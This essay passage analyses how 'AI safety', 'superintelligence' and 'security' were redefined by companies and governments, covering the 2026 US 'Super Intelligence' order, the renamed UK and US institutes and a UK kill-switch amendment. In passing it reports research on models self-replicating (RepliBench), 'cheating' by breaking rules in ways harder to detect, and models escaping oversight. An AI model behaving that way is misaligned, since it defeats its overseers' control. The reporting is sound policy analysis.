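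If that is right, the research on reframing in Washington, which covered debates already under way, is a poor guide to these meetings. García Martínez was often giving politicians their first account of what AI might do, much as experts had when they briefed ministers in 2023. Leicht thought this opportunity had passed by 2025. That may be true in Washington, at least for members who follow technology, but the opportunity evidently still existed among British backbenchers.

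Advocates can also keep officials from hearing the argument. The head of CeSIA, a French AI safety think tank, describes a joint submission that about ten groups made to an international consultation. Most of the groups had publicly called for limits on dangerous AI, but the submission named no specific risk because they feared that an official who disagreed about one would stop reading. CeSIA refused to sign and sent its own version. Its head doesn't think every first meeting should begin with extinction, but he considers the groups' silence a large part of why officials know so little.

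Dean Ball, an American policy analyst who is wary of early regulation, however, came away from the 2026 AI summit in New Delhi with the impression that people in global policy circles have heard of AGI and choose to dismiss it. He says they regard it as an American imperialist idea and consider it slightly impolite to bring up. A longer briefing with more famous American names on the list might only confirm that suspicion. Such officials might listen more readily to someone from their own country, or at least someone with no ties to an American AI company.

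## What happened when firms and governments took over "safety" and "superintelligence"?

The backbenchers whom ControlAI's advisers brief have often never heard the word "superintelligence", so they learn its meaning from the advisers. Advocates seldom keep this control over what their terms mean. AI companies have used both "safety" and "superintelligence" for their own purposes, and in September 2026 the US government told its agencies to call all AI "super intelligence".

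### How "AI safety" came to cover almost everything

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the danger, first called his goal "friendly AI", in 2001. About ten years later, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy proposed "AI safety engineering", a science of building machines that could prove they were safe even while improving themselves. He set it against "machine ethics", the attempt to teach machines to make moral decisions, so the rivalry between "safety" and "ethics" began long before ChatGPT.

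"Safety" had the advantage of sounding like an ordinary engineering concern, as it is in aviation. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, and five colleagues, used the word in this sense. Its main example was a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because that was the quickest way to finish the job. The paper argued that researchers could study such accidents without invoking extreme scenarios. That made the subject respectable among machine-learning researchers, but it also meant that people who worried about extinction had helped to widen "AI safety" to include minor accidents.

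"Safety" came to cover more once AI companies had products to sell. Internet platforms had long called their moderators "trust and safety" teams. When OpenAI opened its models to the public, safety work also came to include keeping the models from producing slurs, sexual content or instructions for crimes, and reducing bias and false answers. The governments that met at Bletchley Park in 2023 for the first AI Safety Summit put bias and privacy in the same declaration as catastrophic harm. Yudkowsky and some others gave up on the word and began, half-jokingly, to say "AI notkilleveryoneism" instead.

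AI safety advocates tend to blame both the companies and researchers who study bias for this. Many of those researchers think the reverse, that "safety" pushed "ethics" aside with the help of executives who talked about distant catastrophes.

### Ten years of OpenAI's prose

Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, examined what OpenAI published between December 2015 and July 2025. They collected 424 articles from its website and 30 research publications, sorted related words into 75 concepts (so that "safe", "safely" and "safety" count as one) and counted each concept by year. They also read the documents that mentioned ethics or that OpenAI had tagged as being about safety. These are some of the counts for the website:

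| Concept | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (to July) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, safety | 121 | 64 | 384 | 687 | 322 |
| Risk | 19 | 45 | 203 | 386 | 199 |
| Alignment | 5 | 57 | 37 | 40 | 18 |
| Ethics | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 3 |

Only 16 of the 424 articles used "ethics" or a related word, and none used it more than three times. The highest concentration was in the announcement of a new compliance chief, where the word appeared only in his old job title at Uber. OpenAI had tagged 52 research articles "Ethics & Safety", but just seven mentioned ethics in the text. The word was more common in research publications, appearing in 31 of the 180 that the researchers checked.

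Wilfley and colleagues describe this as a narrowing of the company's language and discuss it as a possible case of ethics-washing, in which a firm uses ethical talk to protect its reputation. The numbers don't quite support either description. OpenAI hardly ever used the word "ethics", so it can't have dropped it, and a company that mentions ethics only seven times in a year isn't using it to protect its reputation. The counts also aren't adjusted for how much more OpenAI was publishing by 2024.

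Word counts also don't show what OpenAI meant by a word. "Policy", for example, peaked at 143 mentions in 2017. OpenAI was doing a lot of reinforcement learning that year, where a "policy" is the rule a program uses to choose its actions, so most of those mentions were probably not about legislation. "Safe" could likewise describe a chatbot that won't swear or one that won't escape.

The "alignment" row does fit the complaint that companies diluted "safety". Alignment is the technical term for getting AI to do what its developers intend, and it is closer to what people who fear extinction originally meant by "safety". In 2022 OpenAI's website used "alignment" about nine times for every ten uses of "safe" and its variants. By 2024 it used "alignment" once for every 17. Mentions of alignment had fallen somewhat, while uses of "safe" had grown more than tenfold, presumably mostly about other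 things.

### Better models and safer models

The term "safetywashing", modelled on "greenwashing", spread among AI safety researchers from 2022. It means presenting ordinary progress in capability as progress in safety. In 2024 Richard Ren and colleagues, several of them at the Center for AI Safety, looked for a way to measure it.

They took dozens of language models and combined each model's scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score. They then checked how closely the results of popular safety tests tracked that score. If the two rise together, a developer can train a larger model, do no safety work, and still report that its model has become safer. Many of the safety tests tracked capability closely, including a well-known one for truthfulness. Tests of social bias did so much less. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models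 did worse on safety because they knew more.

Ren and colleagues wanted researchers to reserve "safety" for goals where progress is separate from gains in general capability. That would stop companies from claiming credit for improvements they were going to make anyway. But this rule is for directing research, and it can mislead as a definition of safety. A model that makes fewer false statements about medicine is less dangerous to patients, even if it improved only because it got bigger.

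### The case against "safety" itself

Other critics don't want the original meaning back. They think that "AI safety" was always a technocratic frame, and that it suits the industry.

Safety researchers usually look for the source of harm in the model and test the model for it. Brian Chen and Jacob Metcalf of Data & Society argued in 2024 that policymakers can't understand AI's harms by looking at the technology alone, because those harms depend on the people and institutions that use it. A hiring program might pass every laboratory test and still help an employer shut out disabled applicants. In a 2023 editorial in *Science*, Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson asked on whose terms AI would be safe, and called for an approach based on accountability and wider participation.

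If safety is a property of models, then the experts on it are the people who can test models, and most of those people work for AI companies or depend on the companies for access. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied how the AI safety field grew through research grants, prize competitions and student groups, and warned that it could become a monoculture whose members recognise only certain risks and methods.

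*What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) examines 75 safety documents from three companies that make chatbots. In these documents, companies, users and governments share responsibility for safety, but it is unclear who has to answer for a failure. Internal committees do most of the governing, and the companies call for regulation selectively. They describe risk as large, urgent and never fully resolved, so that it requires constant monitoring, red-teaming (paying people to attack the model) and gradual release. A company can therefore release an unproven product and describe the release as part of its safety work. De and colleagues conclude that this language presents the companies as responsible stewards while limiting outside oversight.

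The study used critical discourse analysis, in which researchers interpret how texts establish authority, so readers with other politics might interpret some passages differently. The documents also can't show that they led any regulator to defer to a company. Still, the point about gradual release is strong, and many people who fear extinction would agree with it, since they also object to companies assessing their own work.

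Like AlgorithmWatch's charge, the criticism is much weaker against groups that want a ban. The two complaints about "safety" can both be true, because a company can define the word so broadly that extinction becomes one item on a long list, and so technically that discrimination becomes a test score. It can then concentrate on the problems it can measure and fix without giving up a product.

### Did a wider word shrink the demand?

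In the EU, the call for men to do half the housework faded as the term "reconciliation" spread. By contrast, people worried about AI demanded more even as "safety" was losing its meaning. In 2016 they mostly wanted research, in 2023 many of them signed the letter asking for a pause, and by 2025 they were calling for a prohibition. The obvious explanation is that AI had improved enormously, though the vagueness of "safety" may have slowed the growth in their demands.

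Advocates and engineers popularised the word, and some of them founded or joined the companies, so there was also no clear moment when an institution took it from a movement.

The check on duties and budgets is the most revealing of the five. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI much smarter than people, and promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. It disbanded the team ten months later, in 2024, and Fortune reported that the promised computing power had never arrived. OpenAI's website used "safe" and its variants 687 times that year.

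### From a warning to a product

"Superintelligence" originally had a much narrower meaning. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the word famous with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which applied it to any intellect that far outperforms people in "virtually all domains of interest". He argued that humanity might get only one chance to make such a system do what people want.

The superalignment team used the word "superintelligence" much as Bostrom had. Two years later it had become a selling point, though Bostrom's readers would have found the idea of owning a superintelligence odd. In the summer of 2025 Meta named its main AI division Meta Superintelligence Labs, and Mark Zuckerberg promised everyone a "personal superintelligence" that would help them pursue their own goals.

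Advocates had spent years trying to persuade people that somebody would attempt to build superintelligence, so it helped them when companies announced that goal themselves. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a short statement that cited the companies' goal and called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing it. The statement described superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. It drew an unusually wide range of signatories for an AI policy, including Hinton, Bengio, Steve Bannon, Susan Rice and Prince Harry.

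### Two meanings in two days

President Trump had complained about the word "artificial" since at least July 2025, when he said AI was "pure genius" and needed another name. Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*, traces the renaming effort from there through "supreme intelligence" and a Truth Social poll to the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026. There Trump announced that all American government documents would say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". He said "artificial" made the technology sound fake. In the same speech, he mocked the warning that AI could "kill us all".

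The next day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control for superintelligence" and that prosperity would come from "sovereign nations that adopt superintelligence", as MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* reports. In Bostrom's sense of the word, Kratsios was urging every country to embrace what the Future of Life Institute wanted to prohibit, but in the new official sense he was only repeating that the United States didn't want a global regulator for AI.

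On the same day, 23 September, Sanders and Casar announced their bill to ban superintelligence (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). Bostrom and the Future of Life Institute compare the machine's abilities with ours, whereas the bill's test is whether AI could destroy or disempower humanity. The bill could therefore cover a system that was excellent at hacking but bad at poetry.

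The bill's pause would instead apply to any system trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a level that many existing models exceed. Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, reports penalties of up to 20 years in prison and reasonably complains that coverage conflates the pause, the proposed Department of Artificial Intelligence and the ban. Someone might well want the department but think the ban goes too far.

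### What the order requires and who has obeyed

Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), on 29 September. It directs the executive branch to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI", and adds that the government "will not acknowledge" the old terms in any applicable setting. Its stated reason is that the new name better conveys the technology's promise and "rapidly advancing capabilities".

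The law firm Arnold & Porter explains the order's legal effect in *What's In A Name?* (2026). For now, "super intelligence" means the same as "artificial intelligence" in federal law, so it covers simple prediction programs as well as the most powerful models. Agencies don't have to change existing regulations or contracts. The order places no duties on private parties and contains no penalties. It requires Trump's science adviser to propose a new statutory definition within 60 days, by 28 November, though only Congress can change the statute. The order doesn't specify whether the proposal will be made public.

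Trump has described the policy more forcefully. On 8 October he posted that the White House considers anyone who says "artificial intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY". On 27 October he criticised *The Wall Street Journal* for still using the old name and promised to ban it in official documents "and everything else". IBTimes UK's *Trump Calls AI "A Very Bad and Inaccurate Name"* (2026) points out that his order doesn't claim that power.

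Agencies complied unevenly at first. Three days after the order, the White House website still had the slogan "Lead the World in AI", according to Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), though the order had set no date for the switch. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Trump's "Super Intelligence" Rebrand Meets Uneven Adoption* (2026) reports that most government websites quietly changed the term, and that the immigration agency ICE asked companies for "SI-powered" surveillance of its detention centres. But it also reports that the Pentagon used the old term when it launched a project the day after the order, that the new term was missing from the health department's recent press releases, and that the Federal Trade Commission wrote "superintelligence" as one word.

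NASA took the order more seriously. *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*, an investigation by Space.com, describes a four-phase internal plan that runs into December and includes a technical update expected to break existing software connections. Staff must write "generative SI" but may still use "machine learning" and "chatbot". They may not write "SI, formerly known as AI", even temporarily. One employee compared the old term to Voldemort. Another told a meeting that superintelligence and artificial intelligence already meant two different things and that science communicators had a responsibility to object.

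In mid-November, the Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office, according to a press release quoted in Sputnik's *Pentagon Renames AI Unit to Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The same day, while every flight in the country was grounded, a reporter asked the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, whether AI might be to blame. "We call it 'SI' around here, remember," he replied, possibly as a joke.

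Far fewer people have adopted the term where the order doesn't apply. Only about one in 12 online posts about AI by Republican politicians used it, according to a *Washington Post* analysis cited in IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. In panel discussions at the Federal Reserve, speakers said "AI" 141 times and the new term 25 times. Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as 'superintelligence'* reports that Musk and Zuckerberg switched to the new term on their companies' earnings calls, while the heads of Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet did not.

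"Artificial intelligence", the name that Trump dislikes, also began partly as branding. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, recalls that the computer scientist John McCarthy chose it in 1955, when he wanted money for a summer workshop and needed to distinguish his field from the rival field of cybernetics. Sinha also criticizes the safety movement's vocabulary. He thinks phrases like "sandbox breakout" and "rogue agency" make software sound like a mind with plans of its own, and that laws based on such metaphors will fail to address what the software actually does.

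### The accord and the dialogue

On the day he signed the order, Trump signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of six technology companies. The Associated Press reported that it commits them to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", and House Speaker Mike Johnson called it voluntary. The law firm Arnold & Porter thinks such commitments could still gradually change what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign, which could matter in lawsuits like those against OpenAI.

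The accord is subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and its commitments are about frontier models. The order has the same mismatch, since it justifies the new name by pointing to "today's frontier systems", as Mondaq's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology And Launches SI-Powered America.gov* (2026) notes, but applies it to every kind of AI. Officials and companies still needed a word for the most capable models when assigning responsibilities, because "super intelligence" was no longer specific enough.

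The US and China also differed over using the term "superintelligence". After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the US government announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. According to the American account, both sides agreed to the term. Beijing said it valued Washington's use of it, but called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in a statement reported by The Express Tribune. The two governments still planned to meet, but given this disagreement, advocates can't infer from the American title that they have agreed to discuss superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, let alone a prohibition.

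### Is a ban now harder to explain?

An official who follows the order has no separate word for what Sanders and Casar want to prohibit. As she uses the term, a ban on "super intelligence" would cover spam filters and the software that steers NASA's rovers. Listeners can't hear the space between the two words, and the Federal Trade Commission is among those that leave it out in writing. An opponent of the bill could exploit this confusion by telling voters that the bill would outlaw the chatbot on their phone.

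Some evidence suggests that the new term confuses people. The Census Bureau's regular survey of American businesses now asks whether they use "Super Intelligence", with a note that this was "formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI" (NASA has forbidden notes of this kind). In the latest results, from 19 October to 1 November, 13.9 per cent of businesses said they did not know, up from 9.6 per cent in the previous survey. The share answering "yes" barely moved, from 24.6 to 24.2 per cent, so almost all of the increase matched a fall in "no", as one would expect if firms that don't use AI were unsure what the new term included. But IBTimes UK reports that the data files don't show when the wording changed or whether the results are comparable. The survey also asks about a firm's software, and people might understand the term differently in a question about a ban.

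Other evidence suggests that the proposed ban on superintelligence is still easy enough to explain. Most Americans outside the executive branch still say "AI", so "superintelligence" can keep its older meaning. Jean-Pierre Dubé, a marketing professor quoted in TechCentral.ie's *Trump signs executive order banning the term 'AI' in favour of 'SI'*, thought the new name was unlikely to catch on unless technology leaders adopted it, because the old meaning was so specific. The renaming also led journalists to explain the older meaning to people who might never have come across it. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, explained it to defence readers the day after Trump's speech. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) also covered the fear that superintelligence could end humanity and the bill to ban it.

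Politicians who want a ban have kept asking for one. When Ansari repeated the demand in November, Landes described it as a ban on "artificial superintelligence". Adding "artificial" removes the ambiguity, but it is the word that the administration refuses to acknowledge. "Smarter-than-human AI", which YouGov used in its British poll for ControlAI, would also avoid the ambiguity.

In Talking Points Memo's *Trump’s Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026), Jason Blazakis argues that the new name makes the danger seem normal and shifts the question from whether to build superintelligence to how to win it. Trump does talk that way ("whoever wins SI"). Someone who has used "SI" to renew a passport might understand that Sanders means something else and still find it hard to be frightened of anything with that name. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it. A pollster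 could do so by telling half of a sample about the government's usage before asking everyone whether they would support a ban on superintelligence. Most of the polls showing majorities for such a ban predate the order, so they can't show whether the new name has this effect.

By the five checks, "super intelligence" has so far changed very little besides official wording. It gives press officers and web developers new duties but requires nothing of AI companies. The people who wanted a ban in September still wanted one in November. A new statutory definition could have more effect, but the bill to ban superintelligence already has its own. Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterms and have little reason to write Trump's term into law, and Trump is unlikely to sign a bill that uses theirs.

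## What changed when governments replaced "safety" with "security"?

The year before Trump's "super intelligence" order renamed the technology, the British and American governments renamed the institutes that test it. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June. Leicht doubted that AI safety groups could regain access by calling themselves security groups, because officials would remember what the groups had asked for. A government doesn't have this problem, since it can change an institute's work along with its name.

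### A faulty aircraft and a hijacker

Engineers usually use "safety" to mean protection from a system's own failures, and "security" to mean protection from people who intend harm. An aviation safety inspector looks for cracks in the wing, while an airport security guard looks for weapons. English is one of the few languages with a separate word for each, according to *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group. Chinese uses *ānquán* for both, so an agreement on "AI safety" and one on "AI security" could have the same title in Chinese.

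"AI security" is ambiguous. The experts in Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* use it to mean protecting models from hackers, data theft and tampering. So does *For Policy's Sake*, a post by a lawyer who works on AI governance for a large European company. The lawyer uses "safety" to mean protecting people from AI. Governments more often use "AI security" to mean protecting the country from people who use AI to attack it.

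Loss of control can be seen as either a safety problem or a security problem. It is a safety failure because nobody intends it, but a model that escapes can behave like an intruder. The Hugging Face attack was a failure of OpenAI's own system and, for Hugging Face, a break-in. A "security" institute could therefore study loss of control or ignore it, depending on whether it is willing to treat a model as an adversary.

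### What Britain announced

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the British change at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, listed the risks the new name was meant to reflect: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office and work with the defence ministry's scientists. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle nevertheless said its work "won't change".

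At the institute's launch in November 2023, the government promised to examine everything from social harms such as bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI completely. But the institute's published tests soon concentrated on security. In May 2024 it reported on five language models' knowledge of chemistry and biology, their hacking skills, their ability to carry out tasks on their own and how easily users could get round their safeguards. When Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, told Parliament that the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on", he described most of its testing accurately, but he was also dropping a public commitment to study bias.

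In a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) said his department was addressing bias in other ways, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge. This competition for ways to reduce discrimination by AI started with up to £400,000 of government money. It was a poor substitute for an institute with a budget in the tens of millions and access to unreleased models.

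### Did loss of control stay?

The press release did not mention loss of control. The Center for AI Policy concluded that the institute would now study only harms with "a clear perpetrator" and compared this to worrying about who is flying a plane while ignoring whether the plane is safe.

But on the same day, Kyle said in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* that the institute's scientists wanted to understand how AI could "undermine human control". He also called losing control of advanced AI catastrophic in that speech. Ten days later, in his letter to Onwurah, he repeated a warning from the International AI Safety Report that risks might come from the models themselves.

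The institute's later work supports this. In April 2025 it published RepliBench, a set of tests for whether a model could obtain money and computing power, copy itself to other machines and keep running there. That July it launched a £15 million fund for alignment research. It has since studied what it calls "cheating", when a model goes outside its task or breaks its rules. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) reports the institute's finding that cheating could become harder to detect, and more damaging, as models improve. Burnham's warning in November 2026 that AI could outpace human control was based on the institute's advice.

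So the institute kept working on loss of control after its name changed. The Center for AI Policy also worried that AI running a water system or an electricity grid could malfunction, with no attacker and no attempt to escape. Kyle said much less about this in his announcements. He told Onwurah that his department's work on "AI assurance" would make sure that the economy adopted AI safely.

The institute also grew. Its predecessor, a taskforce founded in 2023, began with £100 million. By May 2026 the institute had £360 million of government backing and roughly 100 employees, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. Two years earlier it had reported just over 30 technical staff, a figure that excluded its other employees. In 2026 Burnham moved it from the science department to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government (the Cabinet Office's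 *Machinery of Government changes*). In October his government promised another £120 million for the institute and £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats (The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*).

The institute still has no legal right to test anything. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States to get access to Mythos, which Anthropic had withheld from the public because of its hacking ability. Even with "security" in the institute's name, security concerns reportedly led the White House by September to ask Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that the institute was testing the latest models again in October, under voluntary agreements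 with the companies.

### What America announced

The Americans dropped "safety" without replacing it with "security", but they justified the new institute, CAISI, largely by national security. The old institute had covered risks to national security, public safety and individual rights. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) kept only national security. CAISI would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

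Loss of control isn't on his list. In 2025 an official could have argued that nobody could yet demonstrate it, but that argument became harder to defend after the Hugging Face attack.

Lutnick also gave CAISI jobs that have little to do with preventing accidents or attacks. It would be the AI industry's main contact in government, help ensure American "dominance" of international standards, and resist "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. It would also assess "adversary AI systems" for backdoors and foreign influence.

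The new tasks soon affected what the institute published. In late 2024 it had worked with its British counterpart to test models from Anthropic and OpenAI on biology, hacking and software development. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. It compared them with American models on performance, cost and resistance to hijacking, and measured how often they repeated the Chinese government's narratives. Some of this was ordinary security testing, but the report was organised around a rival country.

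CAISI's budget stayed small. Congress gave the old institute up to $10 million in 2024, and The Indian Express reported about the same funding for CAISI in 2026. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Chris MacKenzie welcomed the change on behalf of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describing it as a continuation of the institute's core mission. Carvao (2025), a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie's description fits the weapons and hacking tests on Lutnick's list, and Carvao's fits the rest.

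### Was it the name or the politics?

Both governments chose their new names amid a wider shift in AI policy. Trump returned to office in January 2025 and revoked President Biden's executive order on AI. At the Paris AI summit in February, Vice President JD Vance said that pro-growth policies should come before safety regulation, and the United States and Britain declined to sign a declaration calling for "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI. Kyle spoke in Munich three days after the summit ended.

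The American institute's new priorities clearly came from the new administration, which would probably have imposed them under any name. Britain is a more useful case because the same Labour government, in power since July 2024, was in office before and after the renaming. A statement to the UK Parliament shows that, before the renaming, the government was still promising to place binding requirements on the developers of the most powerful models. It had not introduced that law by September 2026. But it also wanted to stay close to Trump and attract AI companies, which gave it reasons to delay whatever it called its institute.

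Australia is a rough comparison because its institute has "safety" in its name. In May 2026 the British and Australian institutes agreed to share information on frontier AI and to study how it could help cyber attackers and defenders (DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*), so two bodies with different names were planning much the same work. The international network that both belong to was originally for "AI Safety Institutes", but its title now includes "measurement, evaluation and science" and neither "safety" nor "security".

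The new names most likely reflected decisions that ministers had already made. The renaming may still have helped the institutes survive. In February 2025 Axios reported that the American institute could soon lose staff, and an administration hostile to "AI safety" might have found it easier to close a body with that name, though there is no way to check this.

### What the word can open

Advocates who favour security language want to reach people who ignore talk of ethics or extinction. Defence ministries, intelligence agencies and police forces have money and legal powers, and the British institute now works with all three. A minister can also defend spending on security when budgets are tight. Ministers justified the October 2026 funding by citing the need to protect infrastructure and businesses from "cyber, biological and emerging AI-enabled threats".

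Trump voters' response to messages about weapons of mass destruction suggested that security can also appeal to conservatives. This is evidence for talking about weapons, but not necessarily for describing loss of control as a security issue.

Recent events also made the case for funding much more persuasive. Two days before the government outlined its funding plans, organisations around the world shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language, so an institute with "safety" in its name might have received the same money that week.

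### How much risk is too much?

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West draw on the history of nuclear power to claim that security arguments can make AI less safe. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, helped develop ways to decide how much risk a society should accept from a technology. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk that people already accepted in everyday life. Engineers can use such a threshold to determine when they must act.

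Starr thought engineers should estimate the risk and democratic institutions should decide whether to accept it, and he held to this during an arms race with the Soviet Union. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI developers and some AI safety groups now use a supposed race with China, along with speculative talk of extinction, to make that decision themselves. The military then adopts AI that would fail the tests it applies to other critical equipment. Khlaaf and Myers West call part of this process "safety revisionism", in which the AI industry keeps established terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" but weakens their meaning.

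Khlaaf and Myers West give better evidence that talk of a race can excuse officials from setting thresholds for AI than that the word "security" led officials to lower them. They don't identify a threshold that was lowered for that reason, and they point out that governments have never agreed on any. They don't object to national security as a goal. They warn that unreliable models would weaken American defences and help China, and they want military AI to meet the strict standards that armed forces already have. An advocate could make that demand to a defence ministry in the ministry's own language.

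### When a risk becomes a threat

Scholars of securitisation study what happens when leaders present an issue as a security threat that justifies exceptional measures. The danger may be real, but the label can make secrecy or unchecked power easier to defend. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, looked for this framing in 25 American texts, including government documents, expert statements and news articles. They marked each passage by theme and counted which themes appeared together.

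The texts studied discuss AI as a security issue in two ways. The first is to name an adversary, stress urgency and call for extraordinary action. The second is to describe conditions that could lead to harm and recommend precautions, often through ordinary regulation. Biden's 2023 executive order mostly took the second approach. Across all the texts, regulation appeared alongside "risk" 66 times and alongside "threat" seven times. "Risk" was about three times as common as "threat", so regulation came up roughly three times as often per mention of "risk" as per mention of "threat".

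Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that managing risks leads to more lasting and cooperative policy than naming enemies. Their counts can't establish that, because they cover which ideas writers put together, not what governments did next. The distinction still helps in judging the two renamings. Kyle talked mostly about understanding dangers, including those with no human enemy, wherever a model came from. Lutnick singled out adversaries' systems. Advocates who want to know what a "security" policy will do should check whether it names an enemy.

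### The race with China

In Washington that enemy is usually China. If the threat is a Chinese lead in AI, slowing down American companies looks like a security risk. Common Dreams (2026) reports that Trump says the United States must win the competition, and that Senator Ted Cruz would rather have American "killer robots" than Chinese ones if such machines are inevitable. Kyle took a milder position in his speech, saying he wanted democracies to "maintain our leadership in AI".

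Greg Casar, who wants to ban superintelligence, attacked this reasoning in September 2026. "It's up to us to end the AI arms race," he told a Future of Life Institute meeting in Washington. He argued that nobody can win the race, and that American safeguards would show other countries that the United States was serious about a deal. He said the safeguards might also slow China, because Chinese models benefit from American technology. Casar admitted that he had sometimes held back for fear of sounding alarmist.

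He still drew on security policy, suggesting export controls to limit the spread of dangerous systems, even though these are a standard tool in the competition he wants to end. His case also depends heavily on his claim that China relies on American technology. If that claim is wrong, American restraint might leave China ahead, which is what Cruz fears.

But the phrase "arms race" can also support an argument for cooperation. At the same event, Bernie Sanders recalled that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had reached a nuclear arms agreement despite their opposing ideologies, and said that Trump and Xi could do the same. Reagan and Gorbachev had both treated nuclear war as a threat to their own countries. The event also showed that language other than security can attract conservatives. It was called the Pro-Human Assembly, and its advertised speakers included Steve Bannon and the Republican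 senator Marsha Blackburn as well as union leaders.

### A kill switch in a cyber bill

In the spring of 2026, British campaigners tried using security language to get superintelligence into law. The government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then going through Parliament, dealt with attacks on essential services and the companies that supply them, including data centres. ControlAI, whose pledge had already called superintelligence a security danger, worked with the Labour MP Alex Sobel on an amendment to the bill, known as NC12.

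The text of Sobel's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026) would allow regulations that let a minister shut down a data centre, or an AI system running in one, during an emergency. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe three things:

- Something had compromised an important computer network.
- An AI system had caused or contributed to this, whether or not it was acting autonomously.
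- The result could be catastrophic, such as large-scale loss of life, serious damage to national security or widespread disruption of essential services.

The amendment would require data centres to install the necessary equipment and hold regular emergency exercises, and would make failing to comply a crime. The minister would have to explain any shutdown to Parliament within seven days, and companies could challenge enforcement action in the High Court. Scholars of securitisation worry about exceptional measures like these, but the amendment provides more supervision than such measures often get.

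The amendment mentions superintelligence only near the end. Every six months, the minister would have to report on possible causes of an emergency, including the development of AI that could "escape human oversight", such as "systems described as 'superintelligent AI'". ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* says this could become the first legal definition of superintelligence. But the wording is looser than a definition, since it describes a broad class of dangerous systems and gives superintelligent AI as an example.

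Andrea Miotti of ControlAI also said the amendment would help if the government believed that someone was developing superintelligence in Britain, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems*. On a plain reading, it would not help much, because the emergency power covers only AI already available to many people in Britain or to providers of essential services, and only after a network has been compromised. A company could train a superintelligent system in private without triggering the power, and the minister could only write about the danger in the next report.

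Eleven other MPs backed NC12, including John McDonnell, on the Labour left, and the Conservatives George Freeman and Sir Desmond Swayne. This is some evidence that security language can appeal to MPs from different parties, although most of the eleven were Labour. The government did not endorse NC12. MPs debated it with many other amendments on 16 June, and Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records that Sobel spoke. The bill went to the House of Lords the next day without NC12.

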